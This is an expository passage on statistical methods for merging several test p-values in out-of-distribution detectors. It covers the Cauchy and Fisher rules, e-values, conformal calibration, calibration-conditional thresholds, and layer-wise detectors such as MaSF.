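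For a uniform p-value, tan(π(1/2 − p)) follows the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. An average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, and so does an average of identical copies. The test therefore has exactly the right false-alarm rate when the p-values are either independent or identical. Chen and colleagues proved that, among generalised means of the p-values and rules based on their ordered values, only the Cauchy and Simes rules have this property.

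Between the extremes, the heavy tail makes one very small p-value dominate the average. When p is near zero, its transformed value is about 1/(πp), so halving p doubles its contribution. For four tests at a 5% level, T has to reach 6.31, so the four terms must add up to 25.3. One p-value of 0.0126 is enough if the other three terms sum to zero, and this is almost exactly the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. At strict levels, nearly all false alarms come from one dominant term, and their rate depends mainly on how often each term is extreme. This would change if several terms were often extreme together without being copies, but for two jointly normal scores with a correlation below 1, joint extremes become rare compared with single ones as the level gets stricter.

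Liu and Xie's proof assumes that every pair of test statistics is jointly normal. Chen and colleagues note that the guarantee for both tests holds in the limit as the significance level approaches zero. It therefore does not establish how accurate they are at 5%. The harmonic mean behaves almost like the Cauchy test because 1/p and 1/(πp) differ only by a constant factor. For A, the Cauchy test gives 0.016 and the harmonic mean gives 0.015. For B, both give 0.073, so neither flags it at 5%, although both come much closer than Bonferroni's 0.24.

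The table compares the false-alarm rates of rules for combining four tests at a nominal level of 5%. The last column gives the highest rate possible under any dependence between the tests. For most rules, this is the exact worst-case constant multiplied by the rule's threshold.

| Rule | Independent tests | Four copies | Worst dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Simes | 5% | 5% | 10% |
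| Cauchy | 5% | 5% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean, no constant | 5.9% | 5% | 16% |
| Fisher | 5% | 14% | 38% |
| Edgington | 5% | 26% | 52% |

The false-alarm rate of Fisher's rule can be more than twice as high under another form of dependence as it is when the tests are all copies of one test. For independent tests, the harmonic mean's false-alarm rate is slightly above the nominal level, but this excess nearly disappears at stricter levels. At a nominal 0.1%, the rate is 0.101%.

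The Cauchy test can fail with conformal p-values because they can equal exactly 1. This happens when an input scores lower than every calibration input. The transformed value is then minus infinity, which prevents an alarm however small the other p-values are. A p-value close to 1 can also greatly increase the combined p-value. If the last p-value of A rises from 0.60 to 0.999, the Cauchy result rises from 0.016 to 0.995. The harmonic mean avoids this problem because 1/p is never below 1.

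### The dispute over assuming some dependence

Vovk and colleagues object to any test that assumes a particular kind of dependence, because a small combined p-value may be evidence against either the global null or that assumption. A single set of p-values is not enough to tell which. Vovk and colleagues cite the statistician Bradley Efron's argument that neither independence nor the positive dependence required by the Simes rule is realistic when there are very many tests. They exclude the Cauchy test from their comparison because it is not valid under arbitrary dependence.

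The argument for less strict tests is that the worst dependence may never occur, while stricter tests lose power on every input. Chen and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off and do not rule out either option. For the harmonic mean of four tests, the worst case requires one p-value to be very small whenever the other three are moderately small, in exact proportions, and real scores are unlikely to follow that pattern.

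The objection is also weaker for OOD detection than for a scientific study with a single set of p-values, because a detector's developers can run it on thousands of held-out in-distribution inputs and count how often the combined rule raises an alarm. If the Cauchy test's false-alarm rate on those inputs is 5%, they lack the dependence that would raise it to 16%. Worst-case rules are most useful when such data are scarce, or when different organisations supply the p-values and nobody has all the scores for the same inputs.

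Sometimes the dependence between p-values is known exactly. In *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025) combine p-values from several photographs of the same plant, all computed with one calibration set. If the scores of the photographs and the calibration images are exchangeable, the joint distribution of the p-values does not depend on the data. Under arbitrary dependence, the chance that at least five of ten p-values are 0.05 or less could be as high as 10%. Under the known distribution, with a large calibration set, it is about 0.006%. This result does not extend to several scores computed from one input.

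### E-values

An e-value E is a non-negative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, describe it as the result of a bet against the null. Someone who stakes one unit at fair or unfavourable odds should not expect to end up with more than one, so ending up with 20 is evidence that the null is false. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20 under the null. Flagging an input when E is at least 1/α therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α.

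Averaging is a valid way to combine e-values, whatever their dependence. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, their average does too, without a correcting constant. Vovk and Wang proved that any other valid rule that ignores the order of the e-values can exceed their average only when the rule's result is at most 1. Multiplying e-values is more powerful but requires them to be independent or suitably ordered in time, so it is more useful for streams of inputs.

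Most OOD scores come with p-values, and converting these to e-values loses a lot of power. A calibrator is a decreasing function f that does the conversion, and it is valid if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One simple choice, f(p) = 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.05 into an e-value of 2.24. An alarm at the 5% level requires an e-value of 20, which takes a p-value of 0.000625, 80 times smaller. The four converted values average 2.63 for A and 1.84 for B. The only conversion back to a p-value that cannot be improved is 1/E, which gives combined p-values of 0.38 for A and 0.54 for B, compared with 0.016 for A under Bonferroni.

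Other smooth calibrators do not help much. In the family κp^(κ−1), which includes 1/(2√p), even choosing κ after seeing a p-value of 0.05 would give an e-value of only 2.46. The loss is large because the calibrator has to work for every significance level at once.

If the level is fixed in advance, a calibrator can assign nonzero values only to p-values small enough to matter at that level. For four tests at 5%, let each e-value be 80 if p is at most 0.0125 and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 80 × 0.0125 = 1. The average of the four reaches 20 exactly when at least one p-value is at most 0.0125, which is the Bonferroni rule. Multiplying the points in the Simes proof by 80 also turns them into e-values. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), every rule for merging p-values under arbitrary dependence that cannot be improved must be based on e-values. However, an all-or-nothing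 e-value does not preserve the strength of the evidence. A p-value of 0.013 becomes 0, while 0.0125 and 0.000001 both become 80.

One can also build e-values directly from the data. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) assigns an e-value to each input in a test group, using a threshold chosen from the reference and test scores. An input that scores below the threshold gets 0. An input that scores above it gets (n + 1)/(1 + c), where n is the number of reference inputs and c is the number of those above the threshold. With 999 reference inputs, nine of them above the threshold, the e-value is 100.

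Because e-values tolerate any dependence, the detector can use the data to choose a different scoring model for each test input. With ordinary conformal p-values, choosing models this way can push the false discovery rate above its intended level. Averaging e-values can also merge the results of several random data splits, but it weakens all except the strongest signals. If an input gets an e-value of 100 in two of ten splits and 0 in the other eight, its average is 20. To avoid weakening signals this way, Lee, Popov and Ren drop the random splits and use all the reference data both to train the scoring model and to calibrate it.

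## Calibrating the final decision on held-out data

Merging rules that are valid under any dependence between the tests don't flag input B at a 5% false-alarm rate, because its four tests might be copies of one another. Held-out in-distribution data can show whether they are. A detector can compute the merged statistic for each held-out input and for the new input, then rank the new value among the held-out values. The rank gives a valid p-value however the tests are correlated.

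### Ranking the merged statistic

Suppose a detector merges four scores with Fisher's rule and has 1,000 held-out in-distribution images. It computes all four scores on every image, merges them into Fisher's statistic T, and stores the 1,000 values. A new input then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of held-out images whose T is at least as large) / 1001.

The argument for its validity has three premises:

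1. The detector can compute all the scores on the same held-out images, so each image has its own merged value.
2. The developers fixed the combination rule without using those images.
3. If the new input is in-distribution, it is exchangeable with the held-out images.

One fixed function then produces every merged value, so the 1,001 values are also exchangeable, and the earlier proof for a single score still applies. The proof needs no assumption about how the scores are related, because any correlation affects the held-out images and the new input in the same way.

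For input B, T is 20.8. If the four tests are independent, about 0.8% of in-distribution images have a T at least that high. The share is about 4.3% if the tests have pairwise correlations of 0.5, and 7.4% if they are identical. The detector therefore raises an alarm at the 5% level in the first two cases but usually not in the third, without requiring an estimate of the correlation.

The component p-values do not have to be valid, as with the early stages of Haroush and colleagues' detector. For example, Reehorst and Schniter compute them from training images and then rank the merged statistic against a separate validation set.

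Ranking also makes Brown's correction and the worst-case constants unnecessary, since neither changes the order of the inputs. The combination rules still differ in power because they order inputs differently.

A single ranking also needs fewer calibration images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 14 separate tests with Bonferroni's correction need at least 1,399 images, while one ranked statistic needs 99. But the component p-values can be too coarse. Suppose they come from 1,000 reference images, the 14 scores are independent, and the rule takes the smallest p-value. About 1.4% of in-distribution inputs exceed every reference image on at least one score, and all of them tie at the lowest possible p-value. The ranked p-value of such an input is about 0.014, so a test at 1% almost never raises an alarm. Fisher's rule produces far fewer ties because it uses all 14 p-values.

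### What worst-case rules are still for

A hospital might buy two detectors from suppliers who each calibrated on private data. The hospital then can't rank the detectors' scores jointly, but each supplier can provide a valid p-value, and Bonferroni's rule requires only those p-values.

The same reasoning helps when developers add a detector later. If the false-alarm rate is at most 4% for the existing system and at most 1% for the new detector, raising an alarm when either fires keeps the combined rate at or below 5%. Once developers have run both on the same held-out data, they can recalibrate the two together.

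Bonferroni's rule can also identify which test caused the alarm. A small ranked p-value is evidence that at least one score has shifted, but it doesn't show which one. If a detector flags every score whose own p-value is at most α/K, the probability of flagging any unshifted score is at most α, even if other scores have shifted.

Joint calibration does not give this guarantee. Suppose four scores are identical on in-distribution data. Ranking the smallest p-value then gives each score a cut-off of 0.05, compared with 0.0125 under Bonferroni's rule. On an unfamiliar input, one score might shift while the other three become independent but keep their usual individual distributions. The chance of wrongly flagging at least one of those three is then 14%, compared with at most 3.75% under Bonferroni's rule.

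### Choosing the rule and matching the inputs

Developers often want to learn the combination rule from data, for example by giving more weight to the better scores. *Weighted Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Classification* (2024) lists several ways to divide data between learning the weights and calibrating. Using all the training data for both steps gives more accurate weights, but it lets the calibration data influence the rule, which violates the second premise.

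Using the same data for tuning and calibration may do little harm. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested this on a classifier that returns sets of labels meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. The sets contained it 89.94% of the time when the method used the same data for both steps, and 90.11% when a quarter of the data was held back for calibration. Holding back that data left 131 examples per class for tuning instead of 174, with no measurable loss of performance. Reusing data could do more harm with a more flexible rule, which could fit the calibration data more closely.

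Trying several rules on each new input is riskier. If a user computes ranked p-values with both Fisher's and Simes's rules and reports the smaller one, the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% can reach 10%. Taking the smaller p-value is a third rule and needs its own calibration. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) gives a procedure for recalibrating after such a choice, which may depend on the new input but not otherwise on the calibration data.

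Exchangeability can fail even if the images come from the right source, because the detector must also merge scores in the same way for calibration images and new inputs. In the plant-identification task of Fermanian and colleagues, averaging the predictions for several photographs and comparing the average with predictions for single calibration photographs breaks exchangeability, because averages vary less than single values. An OOD detector has the same problem if it runs every test on the calibration images but skips a slow test on some new inputs. A change in the inputs after calibration, even a harmless one, also breaks exchangeability.

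### Using the same images twice

Developers with few held-out images may use the same images to compute the component p-values and to rank the merged statistic. Reusing the images breaks exact exchangeability when there are several scores, but it is harmless with one, because converting a single score to a p-value does not change the order.

Suppose a detector has four independent scores and 99 calibration images, and merges the p-values by taking the smallest. When it computes a calibration image's component p-values, it counts that image among the 99 as "at least as extreme" as itself, so none of the p-values can be below 2/100. A new image that exceeds all 99 on some score gets 1/100 for that score, and 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of in-distribution images do this on at least one of the four scores. Each of them has a smaller merged value than any calibration image and therefore gets a final p-value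 of 0.01. As a result, a test at a nominal 1% has a false-alarm rate of 3.9%, and a test at 5% has a rate of 7.8%. With 999 calibration images, the 5% test has a rate of about 5.1%, so the error matters mainly for small calibration sets and strict levels.

Developers can restore exactness by splitting the held-out images again, using one part to compute the component p-values and the other to rank the merged statistic. If they compute the component p-values from the training data instead, as in Reehorst and Schniter's method, they can use all the held-out images for the ranking.

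Alternatively, the detector can treat the new image like the others. It adds the image to the pool, ranks each of the 100 images among all 100 on every score, and merges the ranks. Because it now ranks every image against the same pool, including the image itself, the merged values are exchangeable and the 5% test is valid again. The detector has to repeat the calculation for each new input, but adding one image moves each rank by at most one place.

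*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states a general condition for such methods, taken from Marandon and colleagues. A scoring function may use some in-distribution examples in any way, but its result must not depend on the order of the remaining examples and the test inputs. Only those remaining examples may be used for calibration. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) trains a model on all the in-distribution examples and the test inputs together, then calibrates on the same in-distribution examples, and still controls the false discovery rate exactly in finite samples. This suits batches that are mostly in-distribution, since a model trained on many OOD inputs could learn to treat them as normal.

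### What splitting costs

Splitting the data leaves less for each step. As Lee and colleagues point out, it also makes the results depend on a random division of the data. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (2023) gives a two-dimensional example in which a different split of the same reference data can change which points the method flags. The paper uses e-values to stabilise the result.

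Worst-case rules can also merge results from several splits, since these results come from the same data and depend on each other in unknown ways. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) merges prediction intervals this way and finds that the merged intervals are less random but too cautious, so they cannot match the exactness of a single split.

*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) tested the cross-conformal and bootstrap methods described earlier, along with a leave-one-out version. In the paper's experiments, these methods had more power than a single split, but the advantage shrank as the amount of data grew. Reusing data is therefore most attractive when data are scarce. With plenty of data, a single split is the simplest choice.

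### The false-alarm rate with one calibration set

Even when all three premises hold, the guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has just one. If the images in that set happen to look unusually normal, the threshold will be too low and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as the developer uses that set.

If the calibration images are independent and the merged statistic has no ties, the distribution of the realised false-alarm rate is known exactly. With 1,000 images and a p-value threshold of 0.05, the detector flags an input when its merged value exceeds the 50th largest calibration value. The realised false-alarm rate is the share of all in-distribution inputs whose merged values exceed that cutoff.

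For each calibration image, the share of in-distribution inputs with a larger merged value is uniform between 0 and 1, because it is the image's exact p-value. The realised false-alarm rate is the 50th smallest of these 1,000 shares. For it to equal u, one share must equal u, 49 must be smaller and 950 must be larger. Its density is therefore proportional to u⁴⁹(1 − u)⁹⁵⁰, so the rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution.

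In general, for n calibration images and a p-value threshold a, the realised rate follows

Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)a⌋.

The mean realised rate is ℓ/(n + 1), consistent with the marginal guarantee. In the example, the mean is 0.04995 and the standard deviation is about 0.007. The realised rate exceeds 5% for 48% of calibration sets and exceeds 5.9% for one set in ten.

Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(na), so strict thresholds need much more data. At a threshold of 0.001, the same 1,000 images give a standard deviation about as large as the mean, and one calibration set in ten has a realised rate above 0.23%, more than twice the target. Matching the relative spread that 1,000 images give at 0.05 would take about 50,000 images.

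The beta law requires independence as well as exchangeability. If the 1,000 images are ten frames from each of 100 videos, they carry less information than 1,000 unrelated photographs, and the realised rate varies more than the formula implies.

### Searching for a stricter threshold

A calibration-conditional guarantee specifies a maximum false-alarm rate α and a failure probability δ. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the realised false-alarm rate must be 5% or less for at least 90% of calibration sets. Reehorst and Schniter achieve this by lowering the p-value threshold until the beta distribution of the realised rate has at most 10% of its probability above 5%.

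A bisection search finds the threshold, starting with the range from 0 to 1. Each step tries the midpoint of the current range. If the 90th percentile of the corresponding beta distribution is above 5%, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The search stops when the two ends correspond to neighbouring values of ℓ, which takes about ten steps for 1,000 images.

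In that case ℓ = 41, so the detector flags an input when its p-value is at most 41/1001, or 0.041. The chance that the realised rate exceeds 5% falls from 48% to 8%. With ℓ = 42, that chance would be just over 10%. The next table gives results for three sizes of calibration set.

| Calibration images | Standard deviation of the realised rate at a threshold of 0.05 | Rate that one set in ten exceeds | Stricter threshold for α = 5%, δ = 10% |
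|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 7.8% | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 5.9% | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 5.3% | 0.047 |

With 1,000 images, the loss of power is modest, and detection in the earlier new-camera example falls from 64% to about 60%. With very few images, no threshold is strict enough. Even if the detector flags only inputs that score above all n calibration images, the realised rate is above α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Getting this probability below 10% takes at least 45 images for α = 5% and 230 for α = 1%, compared with 19 and 99 for the marginal guarantee.

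The guarantee follows from the mathematics. Reehorst and Schniter's comparison of combination rules did not use this procedure, so it does not test it.

### Calibration-conditional p-values

The threshold search gives a guarantee for a single threshold chosen in advance. A user who wants to report p-values, or to pick the threshold after seeing how many alarms each choice would cause, needs a guarantee that holds for all thresholds at once. Bates and colleagues provide one by replacing each conformal p-value with a larger number. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the adjusted p-values are valid at every level simultaneously.

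Their method uses the same uniform numbers as the beta law. Let U₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ U₍ₙ₎ be n independent uniform numbers in increasing order. They choose bounds b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every U₍ᵢ₎ is at most bᵢ. They then replace an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) with the adjusted p-value bᵢ. These bounds limit the realised false-alarm rate at all n values of i together, whereas the beta law describes it at one value.

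Many sets of bounds are valid, and the choice among them determines which p-values increase most. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart (DKWM) inequality adds about 0.039 to every p-value when n = 1,000 and δ = 10%. This raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.040, so strong evidence becomes weak. Bates and colleagues prefer bounds from a generalised Simes inequality, which are tight for small p-values but too loose to be useful for large ones, where precision hardly matters. These bounds raise 0.001 to 0.0046 and 0.025 to 0.038.

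The Simes bounds remain too cautious at ordinary significance levels even with unlimited data. For a single test at 5%, the threshold on the ordinary p-value never rises above about 0.0375. A second adjustment, from large-sample theory, gives a threshold that approaches 0.05, but it is only approximate for finite n. Bates and colleagues therefore take the smaller of the two adjusted values at each point and use simulation to tune the second until the combination has the required guarantee. This takes a few seconds on a personal computer for up to 10,000 calibration inputs.

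Ranking the merged statistic first makes these adjustments easy to use with several scores, because each input then has only one p-value. Magesh and colleagues point out that if each score's p-value were adjusted instead, the scores would still be dependent because they share the same input. They prove their own calibration-conditional guarantee for separate p-values.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to get the same kind of guarantee. It treats each setting of a detector as a hypothesis to test. For a threshold λ, the null hypothesis is that the false-alarm rate exceeds α, so rejecting it certifies the threshold as safe.

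If a threshold flags k of the n calibration images, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most k. With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, a threshold that flags 40 images has a p-value of 0.081, and one that flags 41 has a p-value of 0.106. At δ = 10%, the method can certify the first but not the second.

Testing many thresholds creates a multiple-testing problem, because an unsafe threshold might pass by luck. Bonferroni's rule corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds, the corrected test can certify only those that flag at most 25 calibration images. Fixed-sequence testing needs no such correction, provided the order of the thresholds does not depend on the calibration data. It starts at the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones in order, and stops at the first failure. It can therefore certify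 an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

For a single false-alarm threshold and a fine grid of candidates, fixed-sequence testing gives the same answer as the beta-law search, because the probability that a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) variable exceeds α equals the probability that a binomial variable is at most ℓ − 1. Flagging at most 40 calibration images is the same as requiring an ordinary p-value of at most 41/1001.

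The table compares the methods for 1,000 calibration images, α = 5% and δ = 10%.

| Method | Largest ordinary p-value that triggers an alarm | Scope of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-value | 0.050 | average over calibration sets |
| Beta-law search | 0.041 | one threshold, fixed α |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | 0.041 | all certified thresholds, fixed α |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni over 1,000 thresholds | 0.026 | all certified thresholds, fixed α |
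| Bates and colleagues, Simes bounds | 0.033 | every α at once |
| DKWM bounds | 0.011 | every α at once |

Learn then Test is most useful when developers have more to choose than a single threshold. If they want to compare 20 ways of weighting their scores, they can run a separate fixed sequence for each weighting with δ/20 = 0.5%, which allows at most 32 calibration alarms per weighting instead of 40. They may then pick any certified combination, even after looking at the same calibration data. This relaxes the requirement to fix the combination rule beforehand. But they still need examples of OOD inputs, or a good substitute, to find the most powerful weighting.

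The method can also control several error rates together. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined an OOD detector with a CIFAR-10 classifier that returns a set of possible labels. One threshold determined which images the system rejected as OOD, and another determined how many labels it returned for the rest. A pair of thresholds was acceptable only if the system rejected at most 5% of in-distribution images and missed the true label for at most 1% of the images it accepted. Because failing either requirement made a pair unacceptable, the p-value for the pair was the larger of the p-values for the two requirements.

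The experiment used 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for validation, with δ = 10%, over 1,000 random splits. The most refined testing procedure broke at least one of the limits in about 10% of the splits. This matches the permitted rate δ, so the procedure was hardly stricter than necessary. The detector also caught over 99% of shrunken ImageNet photographs, but those were easy to detect, so the result is weak evidence of its power against subtler shifts.

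### A radar detector calibrated on paired samples

*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) applies joint calibration to detecting small targets at sea. The in-distribution data are radar echoes from the sea surface (clutter) together with thermal noise, and a target is the out-of-distribution event.

The system combines two detectors. One is a neural network trained to reconstruct echoes without targets, and its score is the reconstruction error. The other is the adaptive normalised matched filter (ANMF), which tests for the expected signature of a target after estimating the correlations in the surrounding clutter. The system works separately in 16 Doppler bins, which correspond to different speeds towards or away from the radar.

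For each bin, they convert both scores to p-values using target-free evaluation data and merge them as

S = −[w ln p(ANMF) + (1 − w) ln p(network)],

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. With equal weights, this ranks echoes exactly as Fisher's rule does. The two p-values may be dependent, so they compute S on paired samples, taking both p-values from the same target-free echo. The alarm threshold is the value that 1% of those samples exceed.

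On two recordings from the South African coast, merging helped most after a preprocessing step that evened out the clutter. In the bin for stationary targets, the merged detector could find targets about 1 to 2 decibels weaker than the ANMF could on one recording, comparing both at a detection rate of around 80%. On the other recording, the gain was 0.5 to 1 decibel at intermediate detection rates. Without preprocessing, one choice of weights could make the merged detector slightly worse than the ANMF alone on the second recording.

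The false-alarm control is approximate because the same evaluation data supply the component p-values and the final threshold. The p-values also lack the added 1, so an echo that exceeds every evaluation sample on either detector gets a p-value of zero and, if that detector has any weight, an infinite merged score. With fewer than about 200 samples in a bin, such echoes alone could push the false-alarm rate above 1%.

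Reusing the data also undermines one of the two weighting schemes, which is meant to favour the ANMF in bins where the network's average p-value on target-free data is high. When the same N samples, without ties, supply both the p-values and the distribution used to compute them, the average is always (N − 1)/(2N), whatever the scores. If every bin has the same number of samples, the scheme therefore gives every bin the same weight. It would need p-values from echoes that were not used to build the distribution.

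Rouzoumka and colleagues report that the merged detector meets its intended false-alarm rate but do not tabulate the rates it reached. With 1,000 independent samples per bin, the beta law gives the false-alarm rate a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around the 1% target. The real variation is probably larger because sea clutter is correlated across time and distance. Using a separate set of independent echoes for the final ranking would make the marginal guarantee exact. For 90% confidence that a given bin's rate is at most 1%, the threshold would have to be high enough that only five of 1,000 such echoes exceeded it, instead of ten.

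## Combining tests from the layers of one network

A classifier computes new features at every layer, so one network can supply many tests of the same image. The tests are worth combining because different layers respond to different kinds of shift, but their p-values are strongly correlated. The image experiments from 2021 to 2024 mostly used small networks and photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Their detection rates are outdated, but the experiments are still useful for comparing ways of merging the tests.

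### Why layers carry different evidence

Early layers respond to simple features that most photographs share, while later layers respond to features that distinguish the network's classes. Random noise therefore produces unusual features in the early layers, even if the final layer confidently assigns it to a class. In one experiment by Haroush and colleagues on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a test that used all the layers detected every noise image, while a test based on the maximum softmax probability detected none at a 5% false-alarm rate.

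When the OOD images resemble the training data, however, tests on the early layers add noise without adding evidence. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different classes, but both contain small photographs of everyday objects and animals, so their early features look alike.

For other shifts, the useful layer is hard to predict. Magesh and colleagues recorded which scores triggered detection in a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distances from layers 2, 3 and 5 often detected photographs of scenes but rarely house numbers. Layer 4 was more useful for house numbers than for scenes.

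Larger models show a similar pattern. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of image model, including CLIP, which matches images to text. The final layer was usually the best single layer, but averaging its confidence score with those of a few earlier layers often improved detection. The largest gains came from three to six well-chosen layers. In some of the larger models, adding more layers made detection worse.

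The gain from combining layers depended on the model. CLIP's layers differed considerably but tended to assign the highest probability to the same class, so each added information consistent with the rest. In models trained on labelled images, the layers were more redundant, and the early ones gave almost the same probability to every class.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the layers without OOD examples. For each candidate set of layers, they average the layers' scores on each unlabelled in-distribution image. They pick the set whose averages are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. With one version of CLIP and ImageNet as the in-distribution data, this raised the average detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate from 58% to 69%. The rate rose from 43% to 74% on textures but fell from 63% to 54% on one set of scenes. The method averages raw scores and gives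 no false-alarm guarantee. A developer could add one by ranking each new image's average against those of held-out in-distribution images not used to choose the layers.

### Layer p-values for OOD and manipulated images

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) presents JTLA, a detector for both OOD images and adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to make a network err. At each layer, JTLA finds an image's nearest neighbours among the training examples and tests whether their mix of classes is typical. It then combines the p-values from these tests with a standard rule.

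Developers can replace the framework's nearest-neighbour test with another statistic. The framework can also test pairs of layers, to catch images whose features are ordinary at each layer but unusual in combination. Raghuram and colleagues tested it against strong attacks, including one they designed to evade it. According to the documentation of scio, a software library with its own version of JTLA, the original estimates its p-values by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data.

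Haroush and colleagues criticised the JTLA detector for merging layer p-values as if they were independent. The resulting error can be large in a deep network. Suppose Fisher's rule merges p-values from 34 layers whose scores have pairwise correlations of 0.5. With the threshold for independent tests, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes about 27%, by Brown's approximation. Testing pairs of layers adds more dependence, because each layer then contributes to several tests.

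This objection concerns the stated false-alarm rate, and ranking the merged statistic on held-out images would correct that rate. The nearest-neighbour test also has to compare each new image with the whole training set at every layer, and distances become less informative when the features have many dimensions. Haroush and colleagues suggest that these two problems explain why JTLA did worse than the older Mahalanobis detector on simple OOD benchmarks.

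### How MaSF merges channels and layers

Haroush and colleagues' own detector is called MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher. It was designed for convolutional networks, in which each layer has many channels. A channel produces a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network finds a particular pattern. For a given class, MaSF works in three steps:

1. **Channels:** It takes the largest number in each channel's grid and compares it with the values from training images of that class. This gives a two-sided p-value for each channel.
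2. **Layers:** It merges the p-values of all the channels in a layer with Simes's rule.
3. **Network:** It merges the layer p-values with Fisher's rule and ranks the result among held-out images of the class.

Giving each layer one p-value stops layers with many channels from dominating the result.

Haroush and colleagues chose this design after comparing eight combinations of rules. The benchmark's 18 settings covered two network architectures and three in-distribution datasets, with three OOD datasets for each in-distribution dataset. The table gives the average detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

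| Rule within layers | Rule across layers | Using the largest value in each channel | Using the mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 80.1% |

Fisher's rule does better across layers, which suggests that evidence that an image is OOD tends to appear in many of them. Simes's rule does better within layers. Haroush and colleagues suggest that the evidence may lie in only a few channels, or that the channels may be so strongly correlated that adding up their evidence helps little. The second explanation seems more likely, because using a random tenth of the channels still gave an average detection rate of 95.2%.

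Merging the layers mattered far more than the choice of rules. The best version that used a single layer near the end of the network detected only 64.7% of OOD images on average.

### What MaSF detects and misses

MaSF averaged 96.4%, compared with 94.9% for the Gram-matrix deviation, 86.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and 46.7% for the maximum softmax probability. It beat the Gram-matrix deviation in 12 of the 18 settings, lost in five and tied in one. Its worst result was 83.7%. The comparison slightly favours MaSF because Haroush and colleagues chose its rules using the same benchmark. However, two of the designs they rejected averaged 95.3%, which is still slightly above the Gram-matrix deviation.

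MaSF is also much faster. On a small network designed for mobile devices, computing its statistics took 12 milliseconds per image, about as long as running the network itself, compared with 394 milliseconds for the Gram-matrix deviation. The MaSF time excludes looking up the p-values.

For their main results, Haroush and colleagues calibrated every step of MaSF on training images and set the 5% threshold on in-distribution test images, so that the results would be comparable with earlier work. These results therefore do not test MaSF's false-alarm guarantee. Their separate check with held-out calibration, described earlier, supports the guarantee and shows almost no loss of power.

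The guarantee also depends on which null hypothesis MaSF tests. The benchmark results come from testing only the predicted class. This is faster than taking the largest p-value over all classes, but it has the weaker false-alarm bound described earlier, which cannot be lower than the network's error rate. With a network accuracy of 98%, the detector needs a threshold of about 0.031 to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. With an accuracy of 95% or less, no threshold can guarantee that rate.

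Developers can avoid this problem by treating the predicted-class p-value as an ordinary score. They compute it for held-out calibration images from all classes, including images the network misclassifies, and rank each new image's score among the calibration scores. The network's errors then affect the calibration images and new in-distribution images in the same way.

MaSF is weak on OOD images that resemble the training data. When a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100 received CIFAR-10 images, MaSF detected 5.7% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, hardly better than flagging at random. The maximum softmax probability detected 17.6%.

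Giving the final layer more weight in Fisher's rule produces mixed results. Increasing its weight from 5% to 25% raised the average detection rate over four pairings of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 from 17% to 23%, still below the softmax score's 28%. On the main benchmark, the same change lowered MaSF's average from 96.7% to 94.2%.

When the final layer received half the weight, the detection rate of the ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100 fell to zero on all three OOD datasets in the main benchmark. Its final layer has 100 channels, but there were only 500 calibration images per class. Haroush and colleagues explain that the p-values were too coarse to separate OOD from in-distribution images, because every image received the lowest possible value. More calibration images, or fewer channels, would make the final layer's p-value more informative.

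### Eleven scores and a calibration-conditional guarantee

Magesh and colleagues combine different kinds of score as well as different layers. For a ResNet34 they use 11 scores, consisting of five Mahalanobis distances and five Gram-matrix deviations from different layers, plus the energy score. Their algorithm applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the K conformal p-values of one image, as described earlier, but with stricter thresholds. It flags the image if, for any i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

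αi / (K · C(K)), where C(K) = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

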